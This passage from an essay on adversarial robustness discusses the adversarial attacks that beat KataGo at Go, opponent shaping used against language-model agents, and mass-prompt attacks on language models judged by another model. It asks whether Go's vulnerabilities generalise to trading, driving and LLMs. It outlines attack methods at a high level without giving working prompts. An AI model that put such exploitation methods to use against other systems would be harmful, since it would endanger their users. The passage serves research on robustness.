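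Among these studies, only *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained an opponent to take advantage of a language model. Opponent shaping means playing in a way that influences how the other side learns. The trained opponent steered language-model agents in two-player games with two actions per player, sometimes exploiting them and sometimes getting them to cooperate. The agents were still learning, so the ability to adapt didn't protect them. But the experiments used one small model with two billion parameters, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. A closer equivalent of the KataGo attack would be to freeze a strong language-model agent, train an adversary against it, and check whether the adversary loses to opponents that the agent beats.

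### The argument from Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays Go far better than people do, and it learned by playing an opponent that was trying to win. They argued that if even KataGo has exploitable weaknesses, a wide range of other systems probably do too, and that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have terrible consequences.

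Tseng and colleagues gave other reasons why robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. An attacker has only a limited number of legal moves each turn. Playing Go well doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, whereas training an image classifier to resist attacks can make it less accurate on normal images. Novices can also understand the loop attack and learn to stop it. Tseng and colleagues expect that if developers can't make a program robust under these conditions, they will find it even harder in more open-ended tasks.

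Exact rules and a clear winner also help the attacker, which weakens this argument. Wang and colleagues' adversary played its million games with a perfect copy of the rules and a clear result for each game. Nobody can stage a million encounters with a self-driving car on real roads, and a weakness found in simulation may not exist in the real car. An attacker can send a language model millions of prompts, but someone has to decide which answers count as failures. Howe and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a model had complied with a harmful request, and such a judge can be wrong. Go may therefore be easy for both attackers and defenders, in which case failure there doesn't imply that defenders will do worse elsewhere.

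The harm a weakness causes also depends on whether other people gain from the program's mistakes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent gains from every mistake. Trading is fairly similar, since other traders can profit from a program's errors. But most people on the road want to avoid a crash, so a weakness that only a deliberate attacker could trigger would cause less harm in a driving program than in a trading program.

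Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all learned through self-play much as KataGo did, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this training is the common cause. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they may not share the vulnerability. The reason to worry about them is direct attacks such as Howe and colleagues', which are worrying regardless of the KataGo result.

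The Go results are a counterexample to the general claim that a system far better than people on average must also be reliable in the worst case, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. A developer can't use them to estimate how often a trading program would fail against a determined attacker, because that depends on the program and on what the attacker can see and try.
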